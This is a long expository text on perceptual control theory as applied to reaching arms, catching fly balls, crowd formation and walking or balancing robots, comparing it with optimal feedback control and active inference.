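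Two postures put this hand on the target. In one, the shoulder is at 18 degrees and the elbow at 99. In the other, the shoulder is at 117 degrees and the elbow bends the opposite way. The rule moves the arm toward the first because the arm starts near it. It controls the hand without searching for or comparing postures. It does use a small world model, since the Jacobian could predict where turning a joint would move the hand, but the model can be crude. If the arm keeps using the Jacobian's four initial numbers instead of updating them, the next two distances are still 0.05 and 0.03.

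### A straight arm gets stuck

When the arm is straight along the x-axis, with the hand at (2, 0) and the target at (1, 0), turning either joint moves the hand sideways, but the error, (−1, 0), points back along the arm. Both products are zero, so neither joint moves, even though the hand is one unit from its target.

The hand could reach the target if the elbow bent by 120 degrees and the shoulder turned 60 degrees the other way. The mirror image of this posture would work just as well, and the rule favors neither. Starting with the elbow slightly bent determines which way the arm folds, but progress is slow. If the elbow starts at 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the hand is still 0.98 from the target after ten corrections and 0.37 away after 30.

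A higher loop could bend the elbow whenever a large error stopped shrinking. It would have to perceive both the error and its rate of change, because the hand stops moving both when it arrives and when it gets stuck. It would also need a way to move the elbow against the lower loop's corrections, and evolution, learning or a designer would have to connect it to the elbow. It would not need to compare plans, since bending the elbow either way would work. But if a wall stood on one side of the arm, the loop would have to find the blocked direction by trial and error, unless something could predict it.

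### Powers's simulated arms

Powers avoided the trap by controlling different variables. *Arm One* (Powers, 1989) describes his first simulated arm, which reached for a moving target using two simulated retinal images. The 1999 version added muscles and a more realistic model of the reflexes. It had two joint angles at the shoulder and one at the elbow.

At the lowest level, each angle had one loop that controlled tendon tension and a second loop around it that controlled muscle length. Powers tuned these loops for speed, and they completed about 63 percent of a commanded change within a tenth of a second. But they resisted steady loads weakly. When he switched on gravity, the arm sagged by as much as 45 degrees. He compared this to the effect of an injury that cuts off control from the brainstem.

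A second level sensed the joint angles and set the reference values for the first. Part of its output grew with the accumulated error, so even a small lasting error eventually produced enough output to remove it. Gravity then had no visible effect, though the arm took 50% longer to respond. A swinging forearm also jolts the upper arm, and the loops canceled most such effects as they would any other disturbance, without calculating them in advance.

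The second level also used more convenient perceptions. One loop controlled the direction from shoulder to hand, which it estimated by adding half the elbow angle to the shoulder angle. This estimate is exact when the two links are the same length. In the example above, 0 + 90/2 gives 45 degrees, the direction of (1, 1). Another loop controlled reach by sensing the elbow angle. It adjusted elbow and shoulder in a ratio of two to one, which moved the hand nearly straight in or out. The straight arm no longer gets stuck with these loops, because an error in reach acts directly on the elbow. The design always bends the elbow the same way, which suits a human elbow.

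A third level, for vision, was unfinished. It followed slow targets accurately, but when a target jumped, the finger could start off at least 45 degrees off course. This happened because the eyes and the shoulder are in different places, and Powers concluded that the model needed some mapping from visual positions to arm positions. The model therefore still faced part of the inverse problem for fast reaches, which leave little time to correct a bad start. Powers warned against drawing conclusions about real arms from the model and did not fit it to anyone's movements.

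Three joint angles are just enough to place a fingertip, so this arm had no spare angles. Powers (1994), in *Arm with 14 degrees of freedom*, gave a more complete arm seven loops for the seven angles from shoulder to wrist. Three controlled the wrist's position and three the hand's orientation. If the hand's reference was level, for example, the hand stayed level as the arm reached out. The seventh controlled rotation about the line from shoulder to wrist, which lets the elbow swing while the hand stays in place. Giving this extra rotation a reference value leaves only one posture to aim for, but something still has to choose the value. Powers admitted he had not integrated this loop correctly, and changing it had "a number of strange effects".

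### Coordination in people

Marken did compare a hierarchy with human data in *Perceptual Organization of Behavior* (1986), the study of two game paddles and three cursors described earlier. The study supports the idea that higher loops can coordinate lower ones that interfere with each other. But it does not test how people choose among postures, because participants controlled two gaps with two hands, which left only one correct pair of hand positions at any moment.

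Marken's *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, a study of a cursor moving in two dimensions, also tested whether people coordinate movements by binding them into a unit. When he disturbed one dimension, participants did not respond in the other unless the task linked the two. Separate loops would produce this result, whereas a fixed unit should have produced a response in both dimensions.

*The PCT Model of Bimanual Coordination* simulates an experiment by Franz Mechsner and colleagues in which people turned two flags by hand. The flags rotated symmetrically only if the hands rotated asymmetrically. In the model, two higher loops control the flags' speed and the angle between them, and two lower loops each control the speed of one hand. In the model, the hands move asymmetrically only because that keeps the flags symmetrical.

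### A robot on the same plan

Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021) tried the design on real hardware in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*. They drew on the 1999 model and on a 14-joint arm without muscles from Powers's 2008 book, *Living Control Systems III*. The book also includes an arm that learns its own connections. The 2021 robot had four motors, cheap sensors and loose gears, and it held a pen on a graphics tablet.

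Four lower loops used the joint angles to control the hand's sideways position, reach, height and tilt. Four higher loops set the reference values for the lower ones. Two of the higher loops controlled the position of a green marker on the hand, as seen by an overhead camera, and two controlled the pen's angle and pressure. Signals took 5 to 10 milliseconds to get around the lower loops and 180 to 190 milliseconds around the visual ones. The robot calculated its hand's position from its joint angles, but it never calculated the joint angles needed to move the hand to a new position.

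Matić and colleagues then changed the arm and its surroundings without reprogramming it. When they locked the wrist, the marker still reached its targets. An error in reach drove the shoulder, elbow and wrist motors together, so with the wrist locked, the remaining error kept driving the other two until they corrected it. This is a stronger case of varied means than an output that only grows or shrinks, because other joints compensated for the wrist. But the robot had no spare joint, so it lost control of the pen's angle.

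The robot also coped with a tablet tilted by 30 degrees and with a 12-centimeter stick attached to its hand, once the marker was at the end of the stick. It tracked less accurately when the researchers rotated the camera by 30 degrees, which was close to the most rotation it could tolerate. The rotation made every correction point 30 degrees to one side, but the corrections still reduced the error. A loop without delay could tolerate almost 90 degrees, but delay makes the corrections even less accurate, which lowers that limit.

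The robot's speed rose and then fell during a reach, as a person's does. Its reaches of 4 to 16 centimeters all took about 1.45 seconds. This is expected when a loop's speed is proportional to its error, because doubling the distance also doubles the speed. People cover similar distances in only 0.18 to 0.58 seconds, and their times vary with the size of the target.

The robot also slowed down in the tight bends of an ellipse, much as people do, although its target moved at constant speed. Matić and colleagues point out that nobody had programmed it to move smoothly, but the effect appeared because the robot could not keep up with its target. At the highest speed, a simple model fitted to the robot drew the ellipse at about a third of its proper size. The robot's own ellipse was roughly as small, whereas people who track such targets keep to the path.

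The robot shows that loops can stay stable despite a long delay and without predicting the arm's position. Its designers achieved this by smoothing the loops' outputs, which slowed the robot down, so it doesn't show that an arm controlled this way could reach as fast as a person's.

### Testing whether the loops are nested

In *Exploring the Hierarchy*, Marken (2021) divides research on the hierarchy into work on what kind of perception each level controls and work on whether the loops are nested. If they are nested, a lower loop should keep correcting at its own speed while a higher loop is still preparing its response.

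*The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) starts with the demonstration in which a participant resists a downward push before dropping her arm. Muscle recordings show that the resistance is an active response and not just springiness, and participants cannot suppress it. In the reversed-handle experiment, a single-loop simulation made the same growing error as the participants until they recovered, so their fast loop apparently kept running unchanged until then.

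Studies of injured animals suggest that lower levels can also work without the higher ones. Matić and colleagues cite cats that learned to walk on a treadmill after their spinal cords were cut, and rats with motor cortex damage that moved normally in stable surroundings but not in rapidly changing ones. The cats' spinal cords evidently did more than Powers's lowest loops, which only hold the values they receive.

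Marken also tested whether people perceive some things faster than others. He showed people two alternating streams of numbers on a screen. They could recognize the numbers at 20 per second in each stream, but could not see that the streams alternated until the rate fell to about seven. They could tell the order at about four numbers per second in total, and the rule behind the order at about one. People reciting the alphabet also begin to mix up letters above four per second, so perception may limit how fast they can act.

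People using both hands, however, can tap their fingers in sequence at eight taps per second or more. Marken replies that they perceive some pairs of taps as single events and don't control the order within a pair. People do make more order errors within the fast pairs, which supports him. But the theory becomes hard to test if researchers can decide afterward how many taps make up an event.

The 2013 key-press experiment avoids this problem because the action was always the same. Marken and colleagues found that people controlled the shape best even at 50 milliseconds per frame. Control of the motion improved as the display slowed to 200 milliseconds, while control of the sequence improved significantly only between 200 and 450. These results count against theories in which complex behavior is slow only because complex commands take longer to send. They do not show that a higher loop works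 by changing a lower loop's reference value. To test that, researchers could push the arm briefly at many points during a reach and work out which position the reflexes were returning it toward each time.

### Optimal feedback control

Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control in 2002. It belongs to the same family as the optimal tracking models in the previous section. In this theory, at each moment the person makes the correction that minimizes the expected total of error and effort over the rest of the movement. Her brain doesn't have to choose a final posture in advance. She ignores deviations that don't affect the task, such as her elbow drifting while her finger stays on course.

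A loop that perceives only the finger would also let the elbow drift. The two accounts can even give the same rule. Suppose a person looks one step ahead and chooses the joint movement that minimizes the remaining squared error plus c times the squared movement. If c is large, the best movement is approximately the transposed Jacobian times the error, divided by c. This is the rule from the two-joint example, although that example did not take effort into account.

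Supporters of Powers's view have a more basic objection to Todorov and Jordan's kind of model. *Beyond reward prediction errors* argues that it copies engineers' devices, which receive their reference values from outside and compute commands to produce an output. This is a fair point about where goals come from, but it does not by itself predict a different hand movement.

Experiments with two hands show where the predictions differ. When both hands move a single cursor, both adapt to a force that pushes on only one of them, but when each hand has its own cursor, only the pushed hand adapts. Optimal control predicted this, but a loop that perceives the shared cursor and drives both hands could do the same. Optimal control also predicts that the noisier hand should do less of the work. In another study, however, people still moved both hands alike after six minutes of practice, even though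 this added unnecessary movement or more noise from the weaker hand. That result favors a fixed coupling between the hands over a calculation of the best way to share the work.

### Active inference

Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is closer to Powers's theory. In active inference, the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the feeling matches. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* presents the two theories as related, since in both a system acts to keep its sensory input at an expected level.

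In active inference, however, the predictions come from a model of how hidden causes produce sensations. The brain weights each error by its confidence in the signal, and it can reduce an error by changing the prediction instead of moving. In Powers's theory, a loop's error doesn't change its reference value, which higher-level loops set.

Active inference is attractive mainly because it explains perception and movement, including how people deal with unreliable signals, with one principle. But an active inference model may need the calculations that Powers wanted to avoid. In an eye-tracking example in *Active Inference and Functional Parametrisation* (2026), the controller corrects errors of position and speed much as a simple feedback loop would. It then inverts the equations of its model to turn these corrections into forces on the eye.

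### Data that could separate the accounts

The faint target in the previous section has a counterpart in reaching. An experimenter could make a person's sense of her arm less reliable without changing where she senses it to be on average. Active inference and optimal feedback control both weight signals by their reliability, so both predict that she would correct the same apparent error more weakly. A loop with a fixed gain would correct it just as strongly. The test would therefore not distinguish the first two theories from each other.

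In another test, Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999) compared 16 people learning to reach against a force field with several simulated controllers. A controller that learned an inverse model, which converts a desired movement into the forces needed, came close to the human movements but missed essential features. Those features suggested that people use a forward model, which predicts the arm's current state from a copy of the outgoing command. People who have learned to resist such a field typically veer the opposite way when it suddenly disappears. Fixed loops that only opposed the force would not produce this effect, so learning must have changed what people do before any error appears.

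The evidence hardest for Powers's theory to explain comes from patients who have lost the feeling in their limbs. Sabes, in *The planning and control of reaching movements*, describes a task in which the target shifted and participants could not see their hands. The patients were as accurate as other people. Powers's simulated arm could not have done this because, without muscle, joint or visual signals, it would have had no hand position to compare with the target. Sabes takes the result as evidence for forward models. Powers's theory could explain it if the brain supplied the missing perception from its own outgoing signals, but that would amount to using a forward model.

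## Running to catch a fly ball

In the reaching tasks, the target was usually in view from the start, but a baseball outfielder has to reach an unmarked spot where the ball will land a few seconds later. From tens of meters away, she can judge the ball's speed and angle only roughly, so any landing point she calculated from them would also be rough.

*Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) illustrates the problem with three balls launched at 45 degrees toward a fielder 45 meters away, at about 22, 24 and 26 meters per second. The slowest lands 5 meters in front of him and the fastest 5 meters behind. After 0.84 seconds their paths still look almost the same, but by then the fielders in the study had set off in the right direction for 74 percent of their catches.

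### The tangent that rises steadily

In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that a fielder can get to the ball by watching how its elevation angle changes. The elevation angle, α, is the angle between the horizontal and her line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her.

Suppose the ball starts at eye height with horizontal speed v and vertical speed w, and neglect air drag. After t seconds its height is wt − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. It is back at eye height after T = 2w/g seconds, so w equals gT/2, and we can rewrite the height as gt(T − t)/2. A fielder standing where the ball will land is v(T − t) away from it horizontally. Dividing height by distance gives

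tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v)

The flight time cancels, and the tangent rises at a steady rate. If v and w are both 20 meters per second, the ball lands after 4.08 seconds, 81.6 meters away. The table shows what three motionless fielders would see.

| Fielder's position | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| Ten meters too close | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
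| Ten meters too far back | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the fielder who is too close, the tangent rises faster and faster, which is her signal to back away. For the one who is too far back, the rise slows down, and she should run in. *Optical acceleration cancellation* is the usual name for this strategy. In the terms of perceptual control theory, the perceptual signal is the acceleration of the tangent, the reference value is zero, and the output is a change in running speed:

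change in forward speed = K × (0 − acceleration of tan α)

Suppose the fielder who is ten meters too close watches for one second before moving. The tangent is then rising at 0.31 per second. If she keeps it rising at that rate, she will have backed up 2.2 meters after 2 seconds, 5.8 meters after 3 seconds, and the full ten meters when the ball arrives. She will still be running at about 4 meters per second when she catches it, and she will not have needed to know where or when it would land.

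McLeod and Dienes explain why this works. When the ball comes down to eye height, the top of the fraction is zero. If the tangent is still an ordinary positive number, here 1.25, the distance on the bottom of the fraction must be zero too. The argument holds for any steady rate of rise, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to maintain it. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, which drag and spin can change. Chapman wrongly believed that their effect was negligible, as *Paradoxical popups* (2008) points out. By one estimate that McLeod and Dienes cite, drag can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent.

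A simpler rule, keeping the angle itself constant, works less well. While the ball is climbing, a fielder can hold the angle constant only by backing away, even if the ball will land in front of her. She would then have to run forward over the same ground to catch it.

### Fielders on film

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, most of them cricketers, as a bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each from 45 meters away. The balls came straight at the catchers, who only had to run forward or backward. The researchers worked out each catcher's position from the film and calculated the ball's path, including drag.

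The fielders accelerated all the way on long runs and sped up then slowed down on short ones, but the acceleration of the tangent stayed near zero throughout. In a sample of 42 successful catches, it differed reliably from zero in only three. One fielder missed a ball that went over his head because he had started too slowly. The tangent kept accelerating, and he kept speeding up until the ball had passed him, as expected from the feedback loop.

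The fielders were still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a meter or two to cover. McLeod and Dienes tested whether fielders would use extra time to arrive early by launching some balls more steeply, so that the balls landed in about the same place but took four seconds instead of three. The fielder whose runs they report ran more slowly for these and again arrived when the ball did. McLeod and Dienes argue that someone who knew the landing point would have gone there and waited, although they concede that fielders may know it and not use it.

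The argument is weaker if running takes effort, because then a fielder who knows the landing point also has a reason not to hurry. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best ways to pursue a target moving at constant velocity. When saving effort matters most, the best policy is to head straight for the target's predicted location. A fielder following such a policy could spread the run over the time available, so arriving just in time is not good evidence against prediction.

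People are not very sensitive to visual acceleration, so some researchers have argued that fielders cannot use it. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, 2012) reply that one such argument rests on shaky assumptions about how laboratory judgments carry over to natural behavior. McLeod and Dienes cite two simulations in which a system with the limits of human vision performed as well as the fielders they studied.

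### Which variable do fielders control?

Most fly balls also go to one side of the fielder. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in 1995 that fielders run so that the ball appears to travel along a straight line, which they called a linear optical trajectory. A fielder does this by keeping the vertical and horizontal changes in her gaze angle in proportion. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) reports that fielders' paths often fit this account, but reviews two objections. A ball can follow a straight optical path and still be out of reach. And when a ball comes straight at the fielder, its path looks straight wherever she runs, so she gets no guidance from it.

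The main alternative combines Chapman's rule with a second loop, which keeps the ball's compass direction constant. Dragonflies, fish and bats also intercept moving targets by keeping the target's direction constant.

Marken proposed controlling the speed of the ball's image instead of its acceleration. His computer demonstration, *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, compares the two loops, and the acceleration loop misses many balls that the velocity loop catches. The acceleration loop is weaker because it lets small errors add up. A leftover acceleration of 0.05 per second squared is close to zero, but over three seconds it adds 0.15 per second to the rate of rise, more than half of the 0.245 in the example above.

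Marken concludes that the fielder must hold the image's speed at one particular reference value, which conflicts with McLeod and Dienes's argument that any constant value will do. It also creates a new difficulty, because the rate seen from the landing point is g/(2v), where v is the ball's horizontal speed. At 10 meters per second, the rate is 0.49 per second, so a fielder with a fixed reference of 0.245 would back away even if the ball was about to drop into her hands. A higher loop could adjust the reference, but it would have to perceive something about the ball's speed to choose the right value. The two models are easy to tell apart in principle, since a fixed reference implies that the image should rise at the same rate on every catch.

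### Changing the ball's path

Virtual reality lets researchers disturb the ball's flight, much as the Test for the Controlled Variable requires. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people chase virtual fly balls in a space 40 feet square. On some trials, the computer replaced the ball's curved descent with an impossible straight line, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010). Someone who had calculated the landing point while the ball was rising would have run to the wrong place. The researchers concluded from participants' responses that prediction has little to do with an outfielder's movements. Their data also favored acceleration cancellation over the linear optical trajectory.

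The experiment counts against a single early prediction, but a fielder who kept revising her prediction would also respond to the altered descent. Warren therefore goes too far in Brown University (2010), the university's announcement, when he concludes that the finding contradicts theories in which people carry a model of physical laws in their heads.

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) models such a fielder. She knows the ball's true size, so its apparent size gives her its distance. Multiplying the distance by the speed at which the elevation angle grows gives the ball's initial upward speed, and dividing twice that speed by gravitational acceleration gives the flight time. She estimates the landing point in a similar way and updates both estimates as she runs. If gravity is 10 percent stronger than she assumes, she will expect the ball to stay up about 10 percent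 too long.

The researchers tested this by varying gravity and ball size by up to 10 percent from normal. Eleven participants, after one exclusion, each faced 900 balls that started 40 meters away and landed 3 meters from where they stood. The changes in gravity affected which direction they moved. The predictive model reproduced these effects best with a weight of 0.19 on Earth's gravity and 0.81 on the simulated gravity, so the participants had apparently picked up most of the change in gravity from what they saw.

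The predictive model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in average running speed, both sideways and in depth, while a model based on Chapman's rule and the ball's direction accounted for 94 percent sideways and 96 percent in depth. That difference is small, and the shape of the paths is better evidence for choosing between the models. Chapman's rule predicted that altered gravity would have mirror-image effects on forward and backward runs. The effects were not mirror images, and giving the model more adjustable parameters did not correct the prediction.

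The task favored prediction, though. Participants had about three and a half seconds to cover three meters, and the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight. They had instructions to head for where they thought it would land. Under normal gravity, Aguado and López-Moliner found the two models nearly indistinguishable.

At each moment, the simulated fielder aims for a speed equal to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. Like the optimal control models of tracking, this model adds a world model to the feedback loop but no search, so even if the account is right, it does not make the fielder a planner.

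### Running without seeing the ball

The best-known argument for prediction is based on a catch that Willie Mays made in the 1954 World Series. He looked at the ball, turned his back on it, ran, and looked again just in time to catch it. While his back was turned, a loop controlling the ball's image would have had no input.

Most fielders avoid running this way when they can. Postma, den Otter and Zaal fitted ten women with mobile eye trackers and launched tennis balls at them from 20 meters away, some too short or too long to catch. In the eight usable recordings, participants watched the ball 95.5 percent of the time on successful catches, even when running at full speed. As the researchers acknowledge, a fielder who predicts where the ball will land may also watch it, but she would have less reason to.

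The participants also had to call "no" as soon as they knew they could not reach a ball. Chapman's loop does not produce this judgment, because it only corrects the current error. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded that people do not base these judgments on canceling optical acceleration. Fielders therefore seem to use some information about the outcome that the running loop does not need.

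In *Intercepting a moving target* (Zhao and Warren, 2017), ten people in virtual reality walked toward a moving green bar that blurred or disappeared partway through. The more the bar blurred, the more people missed it. They did worst when it disappeared, and their changes of direction no longer helped, as one would expect if walkers rely on what they currently see. In *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (Zhao, 2015), however, participants learned to adjust their heading before a regular change in the target's speed. When the target was hidden after the change, they turned through a constant angle instead of adapting. Such a learned adjustment lets people anticipate the change without a detailed model of the target.

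*Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012) provides better evidence for a model. Twenty-four people used a mouse to move a cartoon outfielder under a ball that disappeared 0.75 to 1.25 seconds before landing. In some trials, gravity switched off or doubled half a second before the ball vanished. People who had never seen these altered flights made errors consistent with assuming normal gravity. The errors of those who had watched them in full about a month earlier suggested that they also took the altered motion into account. Since the ball was out of sight, both groups must have used something they had learned. The study shows that people can extrapolate a flight, but participants sat at a screen and saw the ball's path from the side, so it doesn't show that running fielders normally do this.

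### One optimal control model for both

Running by eye and running by prediction may both be good ways to catch a fly ball. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) simulates a fielder who sees the ball imperfectly and becomes less certain of its position when she looks away. She can run faster forward than backward. Her penalty combines the expected distance from the ball at landing, her uncertainty and her effort.

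At every step, a computer program adjusts a sequence of future movements to make the expected penalty as low as it can. The fielder carries out the first movement and looks again, and the program starts over. This is search in the sense used here, and it relies on a world model.

In the first test, the ball flew 15 meters in three seconds and landed about 6 meters from the fielder. She watched it the whole time. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the ball's compass direction stayed within a band of 5 degrees, and its optical path was straight. The planner had no instructions to follow these rules, but its runs matched them about as closely as people's do.

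Belousov and colleagues then moved the landing point too far away to reach while running backward or sideways. The fielder turned her back on the ball, ran forward at full speed and looked again later, much as Mays did. None of the rules fitted this run. She gave up sight of the ball for a while to gain speed, which is close to a detour, and Chapman's loop has no mechanism for that trade.

How much she relied on prediction depended on the ratio of her reaction time to the ball's flight time and the ratio of the randomness in the ball's motion to the noise in her vision. When her reactions were slow and the ball was predictable, she ran straight to the predicted landing point. When the ball was unpredictable, she kept turning back to look at it, and if her reactions were also slow, she missed. If an unpredictable ball was within easy reach, it was better to watch it throughout. An outfielder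 with a 0.2-second delay and three seconds to run has time to correct her path as she goes, while the catcher behind home plate often has only a fraction of a second in total.

These results make the filmed runs much less informative about what happens inside the fielder, because a planner and a loop that controls one visual quantity can both produce them. Belousov and colleagues describe which run is best under given conditions, but do not show that the brain finds it by searching. Evolution or practice could have produced a simple loop that performs almost as well on ordinary fly balls. Long chases like Mays's are more informative, because the fielder must keep some estimate in mind while she can't see the ball. Even then, she might turn and sprint out of learned habit, without weighing other ways to run.

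### Rings that nobody plans

A fielder using Chapman's rule reaches the ball's landing point even though no part of her control loop represents it. Groups formed patterns in the same way in the crowd simulation that McPhail, Powers and Tucker published in 1992. The simulated people, whom the first section described crossing a field of obstacles, could also gather around a person or place. They formed rings and arcs, although none of them perceived a ring or had a reference value for one.

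If everyone tries to stand 3 meters from a speaker, the positions with zero error form a circle about 19 meters in circumference. Each person's other control loops keep her from crowding her neighbors, so new arrivals spread out along the circle. A few people coming from the same side form an arc, and about 19 people standing a meter apart complete the circle.

Here many parts coordinate without a higher loop setting their reference values. The simulation shows that such loops are sufficient to form the ring, but people in a real crowd can see the ring and may deliberately fill a gap in it. One could test this by opening a gap on the far side of the ring, without changing a person's distance from the speaker or from her neighbors, and seeing whether she moves to close it.

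## Walking robots and whether a controller needs a model

Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, described a simulated six-legged robot called Archy in *Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (1999). Archy stands, resists pushes and climbs stairs. Kennaway wrote that it has no model of its surroundings or of itself and does no planning. Whether Archy really lacks a model depends on what counts as one, and several theorems seem to imply that any good controller must have one.

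### Archy

Archy has roughly the shape of a stick insect. Each leg has two joint angles at the shoulder and one at the elbow, which makes 18 in all. The bottom layer has one loop for each angle. The loop senses how fast the angle is changing, compares this speed with a reference value and applies a turning force, or torque, that depends on the error e:

torque = KP × e + KD × (rate of change of e) + KI × (accumulated e)

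Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Kennaway set KI to zero by default, so the accumulated error had no effect. With only these loops running and all reference values at zero, Archy sinks slowly to the ground, because the loops resist movement but don't return it to any set position.

The second layer has six loops, which control the body's height, its forward and sideways position relative to the feet, its heading, its pitch and its roll. Their outputs set the reference values for the 18 joint speeds through a fixed table in which every entry is 1, 0 or −1. If the body is too low, for instance, the height loop makes all six shoulders swing down and all six elbows open. Five of the six loops act on each front elbow, so they constantly interfere with one another. Each loop corrects this interference as it would any other disturbance.

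Kennaway applied random and rhythmic forces to the standing robot, and it stayed almost motionless. The forces in its legs rose and fell with the outside force, although no part of the control program measured that force. When he switched off the height loop during a downward push, Archy dropped to the ground, and it got up when he switched the loop back on. It also kept control of its body with some legs disabled, though less well, as long as the others could balance it. This is a good example of varied means, because the program has no instructions for a missing leg and the body's errors keep driving the legs that still work.

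Archy walks in a fixed sequence. It lifts the front legs, swings them forward and puts them down, then does the same with the middle and rear pairs. The forward loop measures the body's position relative to the average position of the feet. If the two front feet move 12 centimeters forward, the average of all six moves 4 centimeters, and the body is then 4 centimeters too far back. The loop corrects this by swinging all six legs backward, which carries the body forward.

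Two more controllers sense a landmark. They classify its direction as ahead, left, right or out of sight and its distance as near or far, and each combination triggers one walking program, such as "turn left" or "stop". The control system does not compare the programs' likely results. When Kennaway put the landmark beyond a short staircase, Archy went up and down the stairs to reach it. Archy could not sense the stairs in advance, but it lifted its feet high enough to clear them.

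An earlier version could not do this because its loops kept the body level relative to gravity, and a body of Archy's shape has to tilt with the stairs. Kennaway changed the loops to measure tilt relative to a plane through the feet.

The walking is less convincing than the standing. Kennaway's simulation moves a lifted leg to its new position instantly and ignores its weight, so walking disturbs the body less than it would in a real machine. Archy also shows no sign of anticipating events. A wall in front of the landmark would stop it, and nothing in the program would keep it from walking off a ledge.

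### Setting a target or taking over

Kennaway thought the only similar approach in robotics was the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986. It also builds complex behavior from layers of simple controllers. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* describes a six-legged machine whose controller grew through a series of networks, each adding to the one before. But in a subsumption robot, any layer may have access to the motors, and a higher layer may override a lower one's output. In Archy's standing posture, only the bottom loops drive the joints, and the higher loops set reference values for the loops below them.

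The difference matters when something disturbs the robot during an action. Suppose a robot has to crouch under a beam. With a control hierarchy, a higher loop lowers the reference value for height, and the lower loops keep resisting pushes at the new height. With subsumption, a crouching layer could take over the leg motors. The standing layer's corrections would no longer reach them, so the crouching layer would have to make its own.

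Overriding a lower layer is useful when that layer's goal is temporarily wrong. For example, a foot that is helping to hold up the body has to stop doing so before it can take a step. Archy's walking sequence moves the lifted legs directly, without using the joint loops, so even Archy departs from the pure hierarchy when it walks.

Brooks is also famous for rejecting internal models. In *PCT and Beyond*, Moore (2016) considers this a deliberately strong stance against the robotics of the time, in which a machine sensed, planned and then acted. Moore points out that subsumption robots could build maps.

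### Balancing on two wheels

Archy was not compared with a competing controller. *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Johnson, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison for a different machine. An inverted pendulum is a weight, or bob, on top of a shaft hinged at its base to a cart, which has to keep moving to stop the bob from falling.

The controller is adapted from a four-loop design by Kennaway, who had removed one level from an earlier five-level controller by Powers. The top loop controls the bob's position by setting a reference value for the bob's velocity. The velocity loop sets the reference for the horizontal gap between bob and cart, the gap loop sets the reference for the cart's velocity, and the last loop pushes the cart.

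The gap matters because gravity accelerates the bob away from the cart. For small angles, the acceleration is

g × (bob position − cart position) / shaft length

With a shaft of 10 centimeters, a gap of 1 centimeter accelerates the bob at about 1 meter per second squared. To move the bob to the right, the cart must first go left, so that the bob leans to the right. This apparent small detour needs no plan, because the loops' connections produce it. But the bob never has to move away from its target, so the top loop's error doesn't have to grow the way the shopper's does on her way to the bridge.

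The comparison controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, which applies the optimal control idea from the tracking studies to a machine. Its feedback rule minimizes a penalty on squared errors and squared force. In simulation, the LQR brought the cart to a new position faster, but the bob overshot less and settled sooner with the perceptual controller. When a 5-newton force was applied for 1.5 seconds, the LQR needed nearly 6 seconds to settle, while the perceptual controller's cart hardly moved.

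Johnson and colleagues then tested a two-wheeled Lego robot tracked by 12 cameras. The robot leaned by about 2 degrees with the perceptual controller and stayed within 5 millimeters of its target position after an initial settling period. It swung by about 5 degrees with the LQR, although another laboratory had kept a similar robot within about 3 degrees using a well-tuned LQR. The perceptual controller also recovered from shoves that moved the robot more than 15 centimeters, and one recovery took more than 25 seconds. The researchers could not repeat a shove exactly, so they did not compare the controllers systematically on this test.

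They tuned both controllers by hand and warn that this rules out firm conclusions. The algebra gives a further reason for caution. Leaving aside a limit and a leaky integrator in the second loop, one can multiply out the four perceptual loops and get

force = a × bob position + b × bob velocity + c × cart position + d × cart velocity + a term for the target

The LQR also computes a weighted sum of four such measurements, so the hierarchy can't explain the difference in performance by itself. The weights, the limit or the integrator must be responsible. In the simulation, the LQR's penalty gave squared errors in position a weight of 1 and squared angular velocity a weight of 100. These quantities have different units, so the weights can't be compared directly, but a designer who cared mainly about the cart's position could have chosen a penalty that reflected that priority.

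As in the tracking models, the designer works out the LQR's rule in advance. On the robot, neither controller predicted anything.

If the target position jumped too far, the large error in the perceptual controller produced a large motor force, and the robot fell over. The designers had included the leaky integrator partly to soften such jumps. The loops could not predict that a push would end in a fall.

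### Four legs on loose rocks

In *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, Barter and Yin (2021) describe a physical walking robot they built. It has four legs with three joints each, and its program runs through all the control loops about 230 times a second.

The lowest loops control the torque at each joint, and the next layer controls the joints' speeds. The third layer controls the position and tilt of the trunk and the positions of the feet. The fourth controls the direction and distance of a target. The experimenter enters the target's location. The robot cannot see, so it estimates its own position by adding up its movements.

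Stepping again requires a switch between loops. Each leg has a rhythm generator that disconnects the leg from the trunk loops and connects it to the foot loops, then raises and lowers the reference value for the foot's height. When a sensor detects the ground, the leg goes back to supporting the trunk. This switching is closer to Brooks's overriding than to setting a reference value, although the feedback loops keep the robot balanced.

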